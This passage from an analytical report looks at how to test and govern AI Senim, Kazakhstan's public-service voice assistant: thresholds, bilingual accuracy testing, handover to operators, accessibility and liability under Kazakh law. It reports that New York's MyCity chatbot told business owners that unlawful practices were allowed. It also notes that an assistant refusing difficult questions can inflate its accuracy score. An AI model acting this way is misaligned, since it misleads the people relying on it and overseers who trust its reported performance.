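The assistant can avoid some wrong answers by passing questions to an operator when its confidence is low. Recognition and matching programs can give each result a *confidence score*, usually between 0 and 1. The *confidence threshold* is the lowest score at which the assistant answers by itself. Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers but sends more people to operators.

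The next table applies four thresholds to the same 1,000 requests. The figures are again invented.

| Threshold | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Sent to an operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 830 | 170 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 760 | 90 | 150 |
| 0.80 | 620 | 30 | 350 |
| 0.95 | 392 | 8 | 600 |

Adding a threshold of 0.60 prevents 80 wrong answers and sends operators 70 requests that the assistant would have answered correctly, which is a good trade. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 prevents only 22 more wrong answers and sends operators another 228 requests that the assistant could have handled. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer harms the caller and how long the queue is for an operator. The table also shows that an assistant may settle only 40% of requests because its threshold is strict, not because it is bad at understanding people.

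Two confidence thresholds work better than one. The assistant answers when its confidence is above the upper threshold, hands the call to an operator when it is below the lower one, and asks a question when it is in between. It should ask the caller to repeat the request if the recording was unclear, or name both services if two fit equally well. Komerbay and Apbaz use a simple version of this: the system reads the chosen category back to the caller and transfers the call to an operator if the caller rejects it or the system is unsure. They don't report how often the category was right, and their word error rate (WER) of 16% comes from recordings made outside the call centre.

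This process works only if the scores match how often the system is correct. Staff can check this on a sample of past calls, where about 80% of the requests with a score around 0.8 should turn out to be correct. They should do this separately for Kazakh, Russian and mixed speech. If the recogniser gives Kazakh speech lower scores, the same threshold will send more Kazakh speakers to the operators' queue, including many whose requests it recognised correctly. Lowering the threshold for Kazakh alone would shorten their wait but give them more wrong answers, so the better remedy is to improve the recogniser. The threshold can reasonably differ between services, however, because a caller given the wrong deadline for a benefit can lose the money, which is worse than a trip wasted because of wrong opening hours.

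## Testing the answers in Kazakh and Russian

Nobody appears to have published an accuracy figure for AI Senim in either language. The closest evidence is for eGov AI, the written adviser in the eGov Mobile app, with figures of 84% for its Kazakh version and 86% for the general one. These figures can't support the conclusion that the assistant works almost equally well in both languages.

### The staff tests of eGov AI

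Both figures come from manual tests by staff, reported in slides for an ITU webinar on 9 December 2025. According to the programme, ITU's *National artificial intelligence platform (NAIP)* (2025), the speakers worked for the state IT company NITEC. The slides list the 86% separately from the earlier waves of testing, which ended at 75.3%. Staff put 2,475 questions to the Kazakh version. The slides don't give the number or language of the questions for the general version.

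The slides describe the testers only as staff of the "НАО", a Russian abbreviation for a non-profit joint-stock company. This is probably Government for Citizens, since another slide mentions an "НАО ГК", and ГК is short for "state corporation". Astana Hub also quotes Dmitry Mun as saying staff at public service centres sent the assistant hundreds of questions a day to find its weak spots. If the testers did come from the corporation, AI Senim's owner already has staff with experience of testing it.

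The Kazakh figure is fairly precise. If the 2,475 questions were a random sample of what people ask in Kazakh, its 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 2,475) = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points, which puts the true accuracy between about 82.6% and 85.4%. For the general version, nobody can calculate a margin without the number of questions. If there were 500, the two-point gap between the versions would have a margin of 3.4 points, and the Kazakh version could even be the better one.

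The unstated language of the general questions matters more. If they were all in Russian, the gap between the languages is two percentage points. If half were in Kazakh and eGov AI answered 84% of those correctly, it must have answered 88% of the Russian ones correctly, and the gap is four points.

One set of questions may also have been harder. On the same slides, Tax Helper, an assistant for tax law, has an accuracy of only 60%. If eGov AI were also 60% accurate on tax, one extra tax question in every 13 would lower its score by two points.

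Finally, staff were looking for weak spots so that developers could train the assistant further. Testing this way helps improve the assistant but doesn't reliably measure how well it performs, because deliberately hard questions make the score too low and questions that developers have already used for training make it too high.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose an assistant answers 84% of requests correctly in Kazakh and 89% in Russian. Testers want an 80% chance of detecting that gap (80% *power*), with the usual 5% risk of finding a gap where none exists. The number of questions they need in each language is

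n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 0.05² ≈ 730

The 0.84 in the first bracket is the standard value for 80% power and matches the Kazakh accuracy by coincidence. The size of the gap between the two accuracies has the largest effect on the number of questions needed. Testers would need about 150 questions per language to tell 84% from 94%, but about 5,000 to tell 84% from 86%, the two figures on the slides.

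The questions all have to be different. Asking 73 questions ten times each produces 730 results, but an assistant that lacks the right text for a service will probably fail all ten times, so the repeats add little information about the gap.

Testers need fewer questions if they ask for the same thing in both languages, because only scenarios with different results in the two languages then affect the comparison. Suppose 9% of scenarios succeed only in Russian and 4% only in Kazakh. The gap is still five points, but about 410 matched scenarios are enough to detect it with McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results. The reduction is smaller if the assistant tends to fail on different scenarios in each language, so a short trial run is worth doing first.

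### Ahn's proposal for eGov GPT

In the opinion article of 30 November 2026, Ahn proposes a public test of eGov GPT that would directly compare its answers in Kazakh and Russian. Kazakhstan has agreed to give other e-government modules to Tajikistan, Sierra Leone and Togo, and Ahn expects any government considering eGov GPT to ask how well it serves people in the languages they use.

Native speakers would write the same realistic scenarios in Kazakh and Russian for every service the assistant handles. Several testers would try each scenario, typed and spoken, using dedicated accounts in the eGov Mobile app and at terminals in several of the new digital service centres. Requests that mix the two languages would form a separate group. For each group, testers would check the assistant's guidance against official procedures and record whether it was correct and whether the assistant passed the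 visitor to a consultant when it should have. Because eGov GPT prepares applications, Ahn wants testers to follow each request to its outcome, which the staff tests of eGov AI did not do.

Most of this would work for AI Senim too, but it only gives advice, so testers would have no finished application to check. The test should instead measure what callers know after hanging up. Testers should write down from memory which papers they need, what the service costs, how long it takes and where to apply. If the assistant reads out nine documents quickly, the list may be accurate, but the caller may remember only four.

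Typed requests can also help show how many errors come from speech recognition. People may have no way to type to AI Senim, but its developers can probably feed text straight into the step that follows recognition. If the assistant answers 90% of typed requests correctly and 78% of the same requests when spoken, recognition causes most of the errors on spoken requests. If both figures are low, a better recogniser won't help much.

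Voices matter more in this test than in Ahn's. Age, accent, a bad line and traffic noise all affect the result, and one language could easily end up with the clearer speakers. Handover also works differently. Consultants occupy a fifth of the floor in the new centres, so a visitor who gets stuck at a terminal can walk over to a consultant, while a caller depends on the assistant to make the transfer.

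### A test procedure for a voice adviser

The procedure below follows Ahn's outline, with these changes. The numbers suit a test that should detect a five-point gap.

1. Choose about 20 services. Ten should be the ones people ask about most, according to the call log. The other ten should be services where a wrong answer does the most damage, such as benefits with a deadline, or whose rules have changed recently. Popular services alone are not enough, because a test of the ten busiest could cover most of the traffic and still miss every rare benefit.

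2. Write 21 scenarios for each service, or 420 in total. Give the writers a situation in note form, such as "father, daughter aged nine, birth certificate lost while moving house", and have native speakers phrase the request separately in each language. Translating a Russian script tends to produce Kazakh that nobody would say on the telephone. In about one scenario in five, the correct response should be to hand over to a person.

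3. Write a mixed version of every scenario. Some should switch language between sentences, some within a sentence and some within a word. A second person should check that all three versions contain the same information. For example, "Қызымның свидетельствосын жоғалтып алдым, как получить новое?" ("I've lost my daughter's certificate, how do I get a new one?") sounds natural, but it doesn't say which certificate. If the other versions do, the mixed one is harder for a reason that has nothing to do with mixing.

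4. Make the requests over the channel that the public uses. Bilingual testers should each make all three versions of a scenario on the same phone, so that the voice and the line stay the same. Most people are stronger in one language, so the group needs some testers who mainly speak Kazakh and some who mainly speak Russian. It should also include older people and calls from noisy places. Testers should know the request well enough to say it in their own words, because reading aloud makes recognition easier. Staff should save the recordings and transcripts.

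5. Repeat each version three times with different testers. This shows how often callers with the same problem get different answers. To find out how much the assistant varies by itself, staff can also play one recording to it several times.

6. Mark each answer against the official procedure in force on the day of the call. Markers should listen to what the caller heard, because the synthetic voice can spoil a correct text. An answer counts as correct only if the service, papers, fee, deadline and place are all right, wherever they apply. The same bilingual people should mark both languages, and a second marker should check a sample. If two markers disagree about one answer in ten, a gap of five points may come from the marking.

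7. Publish the results separately for Kazakh, Russian and mixed speech, with the number of scenarios, the dates of the calls and the version of the assistant. The corporation should also publish some scenarios so that others can judge them, and keep the rest secret for the next round. Otherwise developers may fix the test questions and leave similar ones broken.

This comes to 3,780 calls. At three minutes each, they would take 189 hours, or about eight hours for each of 24 testers, plus time for marking. AI Senim normally receives that many calls in roughly four days, so the testers should spread theirs over several weeks to avoid filling the operators' queue. The corporation should also leave these calls out of its usage figures.

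### Sorting errors by harm

In a single accuracy figure, a wrong fee counts the same as a lost benefit. The table lists five kinds of error, with invented examples, roughly from least to most harmful.

| Error | Example | Usual harm | When someone notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong service | Rules for a first birth certificate when the caller needs a replacement | Another call or a wasted trip | Often during the call, because the answer doesn't fit |
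| Missing document | The assistant leaves out the marriage certificate | A wasted trip, sometimes a missed deadline | At the counter |
| Outdated rule | Last year's fee or deadline | Small for a fee, large for a deadline | At the counter, or when the agency refuses |
| Missed handover | A confident answer about a birth abroad that the official text doesn't cover | Weeks spent on the wrong procedure | When the agency refuses |
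| Invented requirement | Five years' residence for a benefit that has no such condition | An eligible person never applies | Possibly never |

Invented requirements come last because they are hard to detect. A clerk will correct a caller who arrives with too few papers, but a caller who believes an invented requirement disqualifies them has no reason to come. They probably won't complain or call again, so their request may count as settled in the resolution rate.

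The order is only a guide, since a missing document can be worse than an invented one. Markers should therefore also grade each error by its likely consequence. An error is minor if another call would fix it, costly if the caller loses money or a day's work, and serious if they could lose a benefit, a right or a valid document. With invented numbers, the published results might look like this:

| Group (420 scenarios each) | Correct on first call | Correct on all three calls | Minor errors on first call | Costly errors on first call | Serious errors on first call |
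| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kazakh | 353 (84%) | 307 (73%) | 30 | 25 | 12 |
| Russian | 374 (89%) | 349 (83%) | 30 | 13 | 3 |
| Mixed speech | 328 (78%) | 265 (63%) | 52 | 28 | 12 |

The gap between Kazakh and Russian is only five points on the first call, but Kazakh speakers get four times as many serious errors. The developers should look at those 12 calls first. If the typed Kazakh versions fail too, the cause may be an official text updated only in Russian.

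If a test finds no serious errors in *n* scenarios, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 420 scenarios, that is 0.7%, or up to about 180 to 210 serious errors a month at 25,000 to 30,000 requests, assuming that real requests resemble the test. Staff therefore need to keep checking real calls after the test.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners find rules and regulations, as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot's answers stated that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Its answers also suggested that landlords could discriminate against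 tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a form of housing aid, and it couldn't give the correct minimum wage.

These were ordinary questions for a business owner, and checking the chatbot's answers to a few dozen such scenarios against the law would probably have exposed the problem before release. Unlike the errors in the table above, these would mostly harm workers and tenants who had never used the chatbot. People checking the answers of an assistant like AI Senim should also look for harm to people who don't use it, for example in answers about guardianship or shared property.

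New York City officials knew the risk of a chatbot giving wrong answers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, on an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," Kim told a panel.

The city still left the chatbot online. It added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, improved some of them and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot, which cost around half a million dollars, "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible budget saving. By 4 February the city had taken it down, nearly two years after the first reports of its errors. The notice on its page said the beta test had ended.

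The chatbot was a small part of MyCity. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the project as a whole was poorly managed and put spending on it at $100 million.

Limiting the questions an assistant answers can be sensible, but it makes accuracy figures misleading, because an assistant that refuses every difficult question will score well on the rest. Testers should therefore report how many questions it answered as well as how many answers were correct.

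### The GOV.UK Chat trials

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) measured both when it tested GOV.UK Chat, a written assistant that answers from official guidance. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots over 18 months.

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 in four weeks |
| Answers reviewed | 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope |
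| Other research | 99 usability tests with five timed tasks each, 15 week-long diaries, 576 surveys | 144 people rating different answer speeds, 12 observed users, 45 surveys |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content, and many of the failures were answers that covered only part of the question. The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers only to questions it answered, then it accurately answered about 79% of all questions within its scope (0.88 × 0.90).

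The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence. GDS reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 people who answered the app survey. If they come from that survey, each has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. Satisfied users may also have received wrong answers without knowing it.

The method behind the accuracy scores is worth copying. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria: faithfulness to the official text, relevance to the question, correctness, completeness, consistent performance, and the risk of embarrassing the government. Each new version had to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on another. Specialists reviewed conversations by hand, and language models scored answers automatically. Automatic scoring would save AI Senim's testers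 a lot of work, but the scoring model may itself be worse at Kazakh. Staff should compare its scores with human scores in each language before relying on it.

Some of the British results don't apply to a voice assistant. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, which users found acceptable on a screen, although they were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster answers. On the telephone, many callers would think the line had dropped after ten seconds of silence, so testers should also time the pause after each question. GDS's account of the pilots includes no results by language or for speech, the two things that matter most for AI Senim.

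The Government Digital Service (GDS) released GOV.UK Chat in its GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026 (GDS, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, and users can choose whether to turn the assistant on. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it experimental. GDS also planned to start testing later that year ways to offer it across the GOV.UK website.

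Outsiders began testing the GOV.UK chatbot as soon as it was available. In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which explains tax to people on low incomes, asked it a series of common tax questions. Its review, *New GOV.UK chatbot*, reports that some results were encouraging and others exposed limitations. Anyone who can call AI Senim could run a similar test in Kazakh and Russian without waiting for the corporation. They would need the official rules, a list of scenarios and some bilingual speakers, but they couldn't see the transcripts that show where an answer went wrong.

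## Human help and users' rights

At the published rate, AI Senim leaves about six in ten requests unresolved, or 15,000 to 18,000 a month. The sources found do not show how many of those callers reach a person. Some probably hang up, go to a service centre or ask a relative. The sources also do not describe the corporation's handover procedure, so any assessment of it has to start from what a good procedure would look like.

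### A good handover, step by step

If the father with the lost birth certificate registered his daughter's birth abroad and no official text covers his case, the assistant should offer him an operator straight away instead of asking him to rephrase. It should make the same offer when its confidence is low, when a caller asks the same thing twice, or when a mistake could make someone lose a benefit. Callers should also be able to reach an operator at any point by saying "operator" in Kazakh or Russian.

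Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives that option some legal backing, because it lets users refuse to deal with an AI system unless another law requires them to. It doesn't specify what the owner must provide instead, so the corporation could argue that a service centre 50 kilometres away is enough. Transferring the caller to a person during the call would respect the refusal much better.

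Counting repeated questions is a simpler way to trigger a handover than using software that listens for anger or distress. It also avoids a legal problem, because the AI law bans systems that determine people's emotions without their consent, unless another law allows it.

If the assistant offers a human operator too late, the caller will say so in their first sentence to the operator, and the transcript will show the same request three times. Operators can't notice the callers who never reach them, so someone has to listen to a sample of the calls that ended without a transfer.

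The operator should receive a short note before speaking to the caller. For the father, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Request | Replacement birth certificate for his daughter, aged nine |
| Caller's own words | "Қызым шетелде туған, куәлігін жоғалтып алдық" ("My daughter was born abroad, and we've lost her certificate") |
| Language | Mostly Kazakh |
| What the assistant told him | The papers and fee for an ordinary replacement |
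| Reason for handover | The official text doesn't cover births registered abroad |
| Deadline | He needs the certificate by Friday |
| Callback number | The one he is calling from, which he has confirmed |

The note should include the father's own words because a language model will probably write the summary and may leave something out. If the summary omits "abroad", the operator could repeat the assistant's mistake. Operators can catch such omissions by reading the request back to the caller, and if callers keep correcting them, the summaries need improving. When no note arrives, the operator has to ask everything from the beginning. If the system sends a Kazakh speaker to an operator who is only comfortable in Russian, both will notice within seconds, but the father may be too polite to ask for someone else.

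The line in the note about what the assistant told the user lets the operator correct bad advice before the user acts on it. Operators should also be able to mark the advice as wrong in the note, so that whoever maintains the official texts sees the problem the same day.

The father then has to wait. A rough estimate is

wait = callers ahead × average call length / number of operators

A caller with 12 people ahead of him would wait about ten minutes if six operators were answering and each call took five minutes. The assistant should give him that estimate and offer a callback that keeps his place in the queue. On days when calls run long, the estimate will be too low, and operators will find that callers have hung up or will spend the first minute of each call apologising. Callbacks fail when people don't answer an unfamiliar number, so a text message should announce the call, and the operator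 should try more than once.

The sources found do not give the operators' working hours. If nobody is on duty at night, the assistant should tell callers when operators will be back, take callback requests and ask about deadlines. Operators should then call people back in order of urgency, because someone who rings on Friday evening about a deadline on Monday morning needs a call before someone with a month to spare. If the deadline in a callback note has already passed when an operator reads it, the process has failed. The assistant should also mention any way to apply before the office opens, such as the e-government portal.

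### Who gains from voice and who may be left out

People with visual impairments have the most obvious reason to want a voice assistant, because a telephone call needs no screen. Ukraine's digital ministry designed the voice mode of its assistant Diia.AI partly for them and for older people, according to *Голосовой помощник в Дія.AI* ("The voice assistant in Diia.AI"). But if AI Senim sends a blind caller a link to a service that requires a face scan, the caller has to line up their face with a camera they can't see. An operator should be able to offer another way to apply.

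Older callers can use a telephone without learning an app, but they may need longer to answer. The assistant should wait through pauses, repeat its answer more slowly on request and send it as a text message that a relative can read. Correct advice saves rural residents the longest journeys, but they also lose the most from mistakes, which are more likely on a poor phone line.

A service that works only by voice excludes deaf people. Diia.AI avoids this by showing each reply on the screen, and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation says users can return to the saved conversation later. AI Senim would need a written version that gives the same advice and connects users to the same operators. People with speech impairments may be asked to repeat themselves again and again, because speech recognisers are trained mainly on fluent speech. The service should transfer users to an operator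 after two failed attempts, and its testers should include people who stammer.

Accessibility is also a legal duty under the Digital Code (2026), which requires state bodies, companies in the wider state sector and others involved in public services to make their digital systems and services accessible to all users, including people with disabilities. The corporation could reply that AI Senim is only one of several ways to get advice. That would be fair if a deaf person could get the same information in writing at the same hours, but not if the only alternative were a trip to a service centre.

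### Orazaly's argument and the case for self-service

In *Digital Government Should Not Leave People Behind*, a reader's opinion piece in The Astana Times, Alikhan Orazaly (2026) argues that putting a service online doesn't automatically make it accessible. Someone who uses WhatsApp and watches YouTube may still be unable to use an electronic signature or find the right service. Orazaly therefore wants every major digital service to keep a simple alternative for people who can't use it alone.

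Orazaly also proposes designing services around what citizens need to know, offering permanent training outside the large cities, and measuring whether people manage to use a service. For AI Senim, the last proposal would mean counting the callers who went on to apply successfully as well as the number of calls.

Orazaly reports that Government for Citizens taught digital skills to more than 18,000 people from rural communities in 2026. That is a useful start, but more than seven million people live in rural Kazakhstan, so the courses reached roughly one in 400. The figure also doesn't show how many participants could use a service on their own afterwards.

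The corporation's website, gov4c.kz, also advertises a personal manager who visits people at home and helps them obtain a public service. The manager charges a fee, so this doesn't replace free help for people who can't use the digital version.

The government's case for self-service starts with convenience. PrimeMinister.kz reports that 90.4% of public services are available electronically, and gives a figure of 95.9% for smartphone availability. The smartphone figure can't be higher if both are shares of the same services, so it may be a share of only the electronic ones. In that case, about 87% of all services would be available by smartphone (0.904 × 0.959). Birbayeva reports that Konyashkin presented eGov GPT as a way to get services without visiting a centre.

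People who do visit service centres will increasingly find self-service terminals there. By 17 November 2026, nine digital service centres were open, according to Ahn. The first opened in Zhezkazgan in June and the latest in Taraz, days before that count. Self-service with eGov GPT takes up 70% of the floor space, and consultants work in another 20%. In August, Bektenov instructed regional administrations to convert service centres to this format in every region by the end of the year. Kazakhstan has 17 regions and three cities of equal rank, so at least 11 of these 20 areas had no such centre in mid-November.

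The two positions overlap, since Orazaly accepts that automation can free staff for complicated cases, which is one of the best arguments for the new centres. Floor space is a poor measure of help, because ten consultants can work in a small area while an empty terminal takes up as much room as a busy one. It would be more useful to know how long visitors wait for a consultant and whether they can see one without trying a terminal first. If they can, the new centres meet most of Orazaly's demand. If consultants see only people who could not get what they needed from a terminal, those with the fewest digital skills will wait the longest.

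AI Senim, which works by telephone, can shorten the queue for an operator by handling simple questions, but it can also become another obstacle before callers join that queue.

### What Kazakh law requires

The rules are new. The AI law took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *Special edition №278*. The new Constitution was due to take effect on 1 July, as the Uzbek news agency UzA reported in *Kazakhstan adopts a new constitution* (2026), and the Digital Code came into force on 12 July, according to Moore Kazakhstan's *Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan*. Parliament also amended the personal data law, with changes starting in July and August. We found no court decision applying these rules to a public assistant. The English versions are unofficial translations, so the corporation's lawyers should work from the Kazakh and Russian texts.

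The new Constitution guarantees legal protection of personal data, "including through the use of digital technologies", and of the secrecy of telephone conversations. Bektenov called this the first time the country had put digital rights in its constitution, according to primeminister.kz's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Takes Part in Digital Qazaqstan 2026 Forum* (2026). More detailed rules may follow, since primeminister.kz's *Kazakhstan to Strengthen Protection of Citizens’ Personal Data* reports that Madiyev has presented plans to implement the data provision.

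#### Telling callers that they are speaking to a machine

Under the AI law, owners must inform users when a service uses AI. They must also provide complete information about how the system works and its limits, and let users see the user agreement before they start. This is easy on a website, but callers are unlikely to listen to a user agreement over the phone, so the corporation could publish it online and offer to send a link. The call could open with a message such as "You are speaking to a computer program. It can make mistakes. Say 'operator' at any time to speak to a person."

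A separate rule requires synthetic audio that imitates a person's voice to carry a warning and a machine-readable mark. The rule probably applies if AI Senim's voice copies a real announcer. It is less clear whether it applies to a voice that resembles no particular person, but the opening message would serve as the warning either way.

Uzbekistan's public services portal goes further, warning in its *Information on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI answers are advisory and may be wrong or out of date. The warning is honest but doesn't help a caller work out which answer to distrust. A more useful message would name the rule behind a deadline and give the date staff last checked it.

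#### Keeping recordings

A recording of a call is probably personal data even if the caller never gives a name. Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026) explains that the definition now centres on identifiers, and that details which weren't personal data before may be when combined with an identifier. The state keeps a database of the mobile numbers of people who use its digital services, so it could match many callers to their names.

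The law *On Personal Data and their Protection* (2013) generally requires consent to collect such data, unless one of its exceptions applies. In the version that preceded this year's amendments, the consent has to include the following:

- the operator's name and identification number
- the person's name
- how long the consent lasts
- whether the operator may pass the data to others or send it abroad
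- whether the data will appear in public sources
- a list of the data collected

A caller who says "yes" after a beep has hardly agreed to all that. Getting full consent would also conflict with offering advice without identification, because the corporation would have to ask for a name it doesn't otherwise need. The personal data law forbids processing more data than the purpose requires. The corporation should find out whether another law lets it record advice calls without consent. If none does, it could offer callers a way to get advice without being recorded.

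The same law limits the use of data to the purpose it was collected for. If the corporation records calls to check the quality of answers, it can't assume that a developer may use the recordings to train a speech recogniser. Sending the audio to a foreign cloud service for recognition would raise the question of consent to transfers abroad.

Callers can ask for their data to be deleted under the Digital Code, but the right has broad exceptions, including one for data needed to provide public services. None of these provisions sets a period for keeping recordings of advice calls. Deleting them after a week would protect privacy but destroy the evidence of bad advice before most people discovered it. A better rule would be to keep each recording for as long as the caller can still complain about the advice, restrict who can listen to it, and then delete it.

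#### Responsibility for wrong advice

The AI law makes owners and holders of a system responsible for making sure its results comply with the law. It also divides responsibility among everyone who creates and operates the system, according to their role. If AI Senim gives an outdated deadline, the ministry may have changed the rule without telling the corporation, staff may not have updated the text, or the developer may have made a mistake. The caller can't be expected to know which, so the corporation should accept the complaint and settle the matter with its suppliers and the ministries afterwards.

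Owners must also manage risks and review them at least once a year. They classify their own systems as minimal, medium or high risk, based on what would happen if the system were disrupted or stopped working. This test works better for a power station than for an adviser. If AI Senim stopped working for a day, people would ring an operator, but they could lose benefits if it gave confidently worded wrong answers for a week. The corporation should therefore include wrong answers in its own risk review, even if the classification doesn't depend on them.

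The AI law forbids discrimination based on language in the operation of AI systems. Whether a higher error rate in Kazakh would count as discrimination is untested, but a corporation that knew of a large gap and did nothing about it would have a weak defence.

The new legal article published by zakonpravo.kz bans automated processing of personal data that creates, changes or ends someone's rights, unless the person consents or a law allows it. Advice alone doesn't do this, so the ban would matter mainly if AI Senim began to decide who qualifies for a benefit. The article also requires those who process data automatically to explain the procedure and let people object, which could already apply to software that transcribes calls.

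### A deadline missed after wrong advice

Suppose a man in a village near Taraz rings AI Senim on 2 March and asks how long he has to claim a one-off payment. The assistant answers 60 days, but the rule changed in January and he has only 30. He applies after 45 days, and the agency rejects his application as late.

His first problem is proof:

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show | Weakness |
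| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| His phone's call log | The man | When he rang and for how long | Nothing about the advice |
| The recording | Probably the corporation or a supplier | What he asked and what he heard | Someone may already have deleted it |
| The transcript and the official text used | Probably the corporation or a supplier | Why the answer was wrong | Recognition errors in the transcript |
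| A text message summarising the advice | The man, if the assistant sent one | The wrong deadline in writing | Nothing found shows that AI Senim sends these |
| The written refusal | The man and the agency | That lateness was the reason | Nothing about the advice |

The Digital Code requires state systems to record requests for a citizen's data in that citizen's account on the government portal. But answering a general question about a deadline doesn't require the caller's data, so the call probably won't appear in their account.

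The user should write down what they remember and immediately ask the corporation to preserve the recording and give them a copy. The Digital Code gives people a right to access their own data once they have proved their identity. Under the AI law, the user can also ask the owner to explain a result that affected their rights, as set out in the user agreement and the law. If the corporation mishandles the recording, the user can contact the data protection authority. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Kazakhstan* says this authority reviews individuals' requests about how others process their data. The authority is currently the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, which also promotes the state's AI assistants.

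#### Complaining through eOtinish

eOtinish is the state's online platform for requests and complaints. It received more than five million submissions in 2025, of which complaints about state bodies made up 5–7%, or about 250,000 to 350,000, according to the newspaper Ak Zhaiyk's *Жалобы чиновникам теперь поможет составлять искусственный интеллект* (2026) ("AI will now help write complaints to officials"). In the new version, eOtinish 2.0, he would do the following:

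1. Describe the problem in ordinary words.
2. Check which state body the system suggests, and change it if necessary.
3. Check the text and sign it with an electronic signature or through eGov Mobile.
4. Follow its progress in his account.

The authorities normally have 15 working days to deal with a formal submission. The platform also has an AI helper that answers common questions within minutes, without one. That may be enough for someone who wants to know a fee, but this man needs an official reply, so he should make sure he files the complaint.

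The applicant has two complaints that need to go to different places. One asks the agency to reconsider its refusal, and the other is about the corporation's advice. If the system sends both to the agency, the agency may simply confirm that he applied late.

AI may also read what the caller sends. In August, Alibek Sailanbayev, NITEC's managing director for AI, said software would be able to mark submissions as spam or unfounded and draft replies for an official to check, as Ak Zhaiyk reported in *Конец отпискам?* (2026) ("An end to brush-offs?"). Preparing a reply would then take minutes instead of hours, and an official working that quickly could easily approve a draft that treats the caller's case as an ordinary late application. The caller's first sentence should therefore state the wrong advice he received and the date and time of the call.

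Signing a complaint is another obstacle. He may have rung AI Senim because he has no electronic signature and doesn't use the app. The Constitution gives citizens the right to address state bodies in person, and service centre staff should be ready to help people like him put a complaint in writing.

#### What he can get back

The best outcome would be for the agency to accept his late application. That depends on the rules for that payment, particularly whether they allow an extension for a good reason. The Digital Code provides for a specialist to review some fully automated decisions, but not the advice. This review would help him only if a program refused him without any human involvement.

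Otherwise he can seek compensation. Under the AI law, the Civil Code covers damage caused by AI systems, and the Digital Code makes owners liable for harm from their unlawful acts or failures to act, within the limits set by other laws. He would probably have to show that the assistant gave him the wrong deadline, that he relied on it, and that he would otherwise have applied in time and received the money. The corporation could argue that a mistaken answer isn't an unlawful act. He could reply that the law makes the owner responsible for making sure the system's results comply with it, and that a deadline twice as long as the real one doesn't comply.

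The Constitution provides for state compensation for unlawful acts by state bodies and their officials. Government for Citizens is a state corporation, so it isn't certain that this covers its assistant. A user can go to court, but over a small payment the cost and effort may exceed the loss.

The corporation and the ministries could spare people that choice by agreeing that documented wrong advice from AI Senim is a good reason to accept a late application. Where the law doesn't allow this, they would need to have the rules changed. Callers would still need a recording or text message showing what the assistant told them.

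## What the published figures show

If AI Senim resolves 40% of 25,000 to 30,000 requests a month, it resolves 10,000 to 12,000 and leaves 15,000 to 18,000 unresolved. These counts are rounded, and a call about two documents may count as one request or two. The bigger problem is that no public definition of "resolved" has turned up.

### How much traffic AI Senim handles

The corporation's 1414 contact centre is far busier. It received 20.0 million requests in 2021, 23.1 million in 2022 and 29.3 million in 2023, according to eGov.kz's *Integrated Call Center 1414* (2024). The 2023 total averages about 2.4 million a month, and AI Senim's traffic would be about 1% of that. This compares only their size, because nobody has confirmed that AI Senim answers calls to 1414. The 2023 total is also three years old.

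The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *135.5 thousand citizens’ appeals received by the contact center* (2026) reports that operators were handling 13,000 to 14,000 requests a day in January 2026, but it is unclear which contact centre this newer figure covers. The article mentions calls to 1414 but describes a visit to the finance ministry's service centre. If the figure covers everything that 1414's operators handle, AI Senim's traffic equals 6–8% of it, but if it covers only the finance ministry's centre, the two can't be compared.

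The older voice robot on 1414 is a closer match. People used it more than five million times in 2023, according to Government for Citizens' *More than 30 million calls received by 1414 in 2023* (2024). That is about 417,000 times a month, or 14 to 17 times AI Senim's traffic. A "use" may include callers who heard the greeting and went straight to an operator. Even so, the difference makes it less likely that AI Senim is the old robot with a new name and more services. It could be a newer program that takes a small part of the calls, or the corporation may now count uses more strictly.

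Some of the requests that AI Senim leaves unresolved may be about services it doesn't cover. Operators at 1414 advise on 1,327 services, counting subtypes, while AI Senim advises on just over 100. If, for example, 6,000 of 27,500 requests concerned services outside its list, it would have resolved 11,000 of the remaining 21,500, or 51%. Anyone running the assistant should report these requests separately, because new texts would fix them but not failures on services it already covers.

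### Four meanings of "resolved"

The operator of a voice assistant can use any of four rules to count a request as resolved: the user hung up, didn't ask for a person, didn't return within a set number of days, or obtained the service. The table applies these rules to the same 1,000 invented requests. Each row also applies the rules above it.

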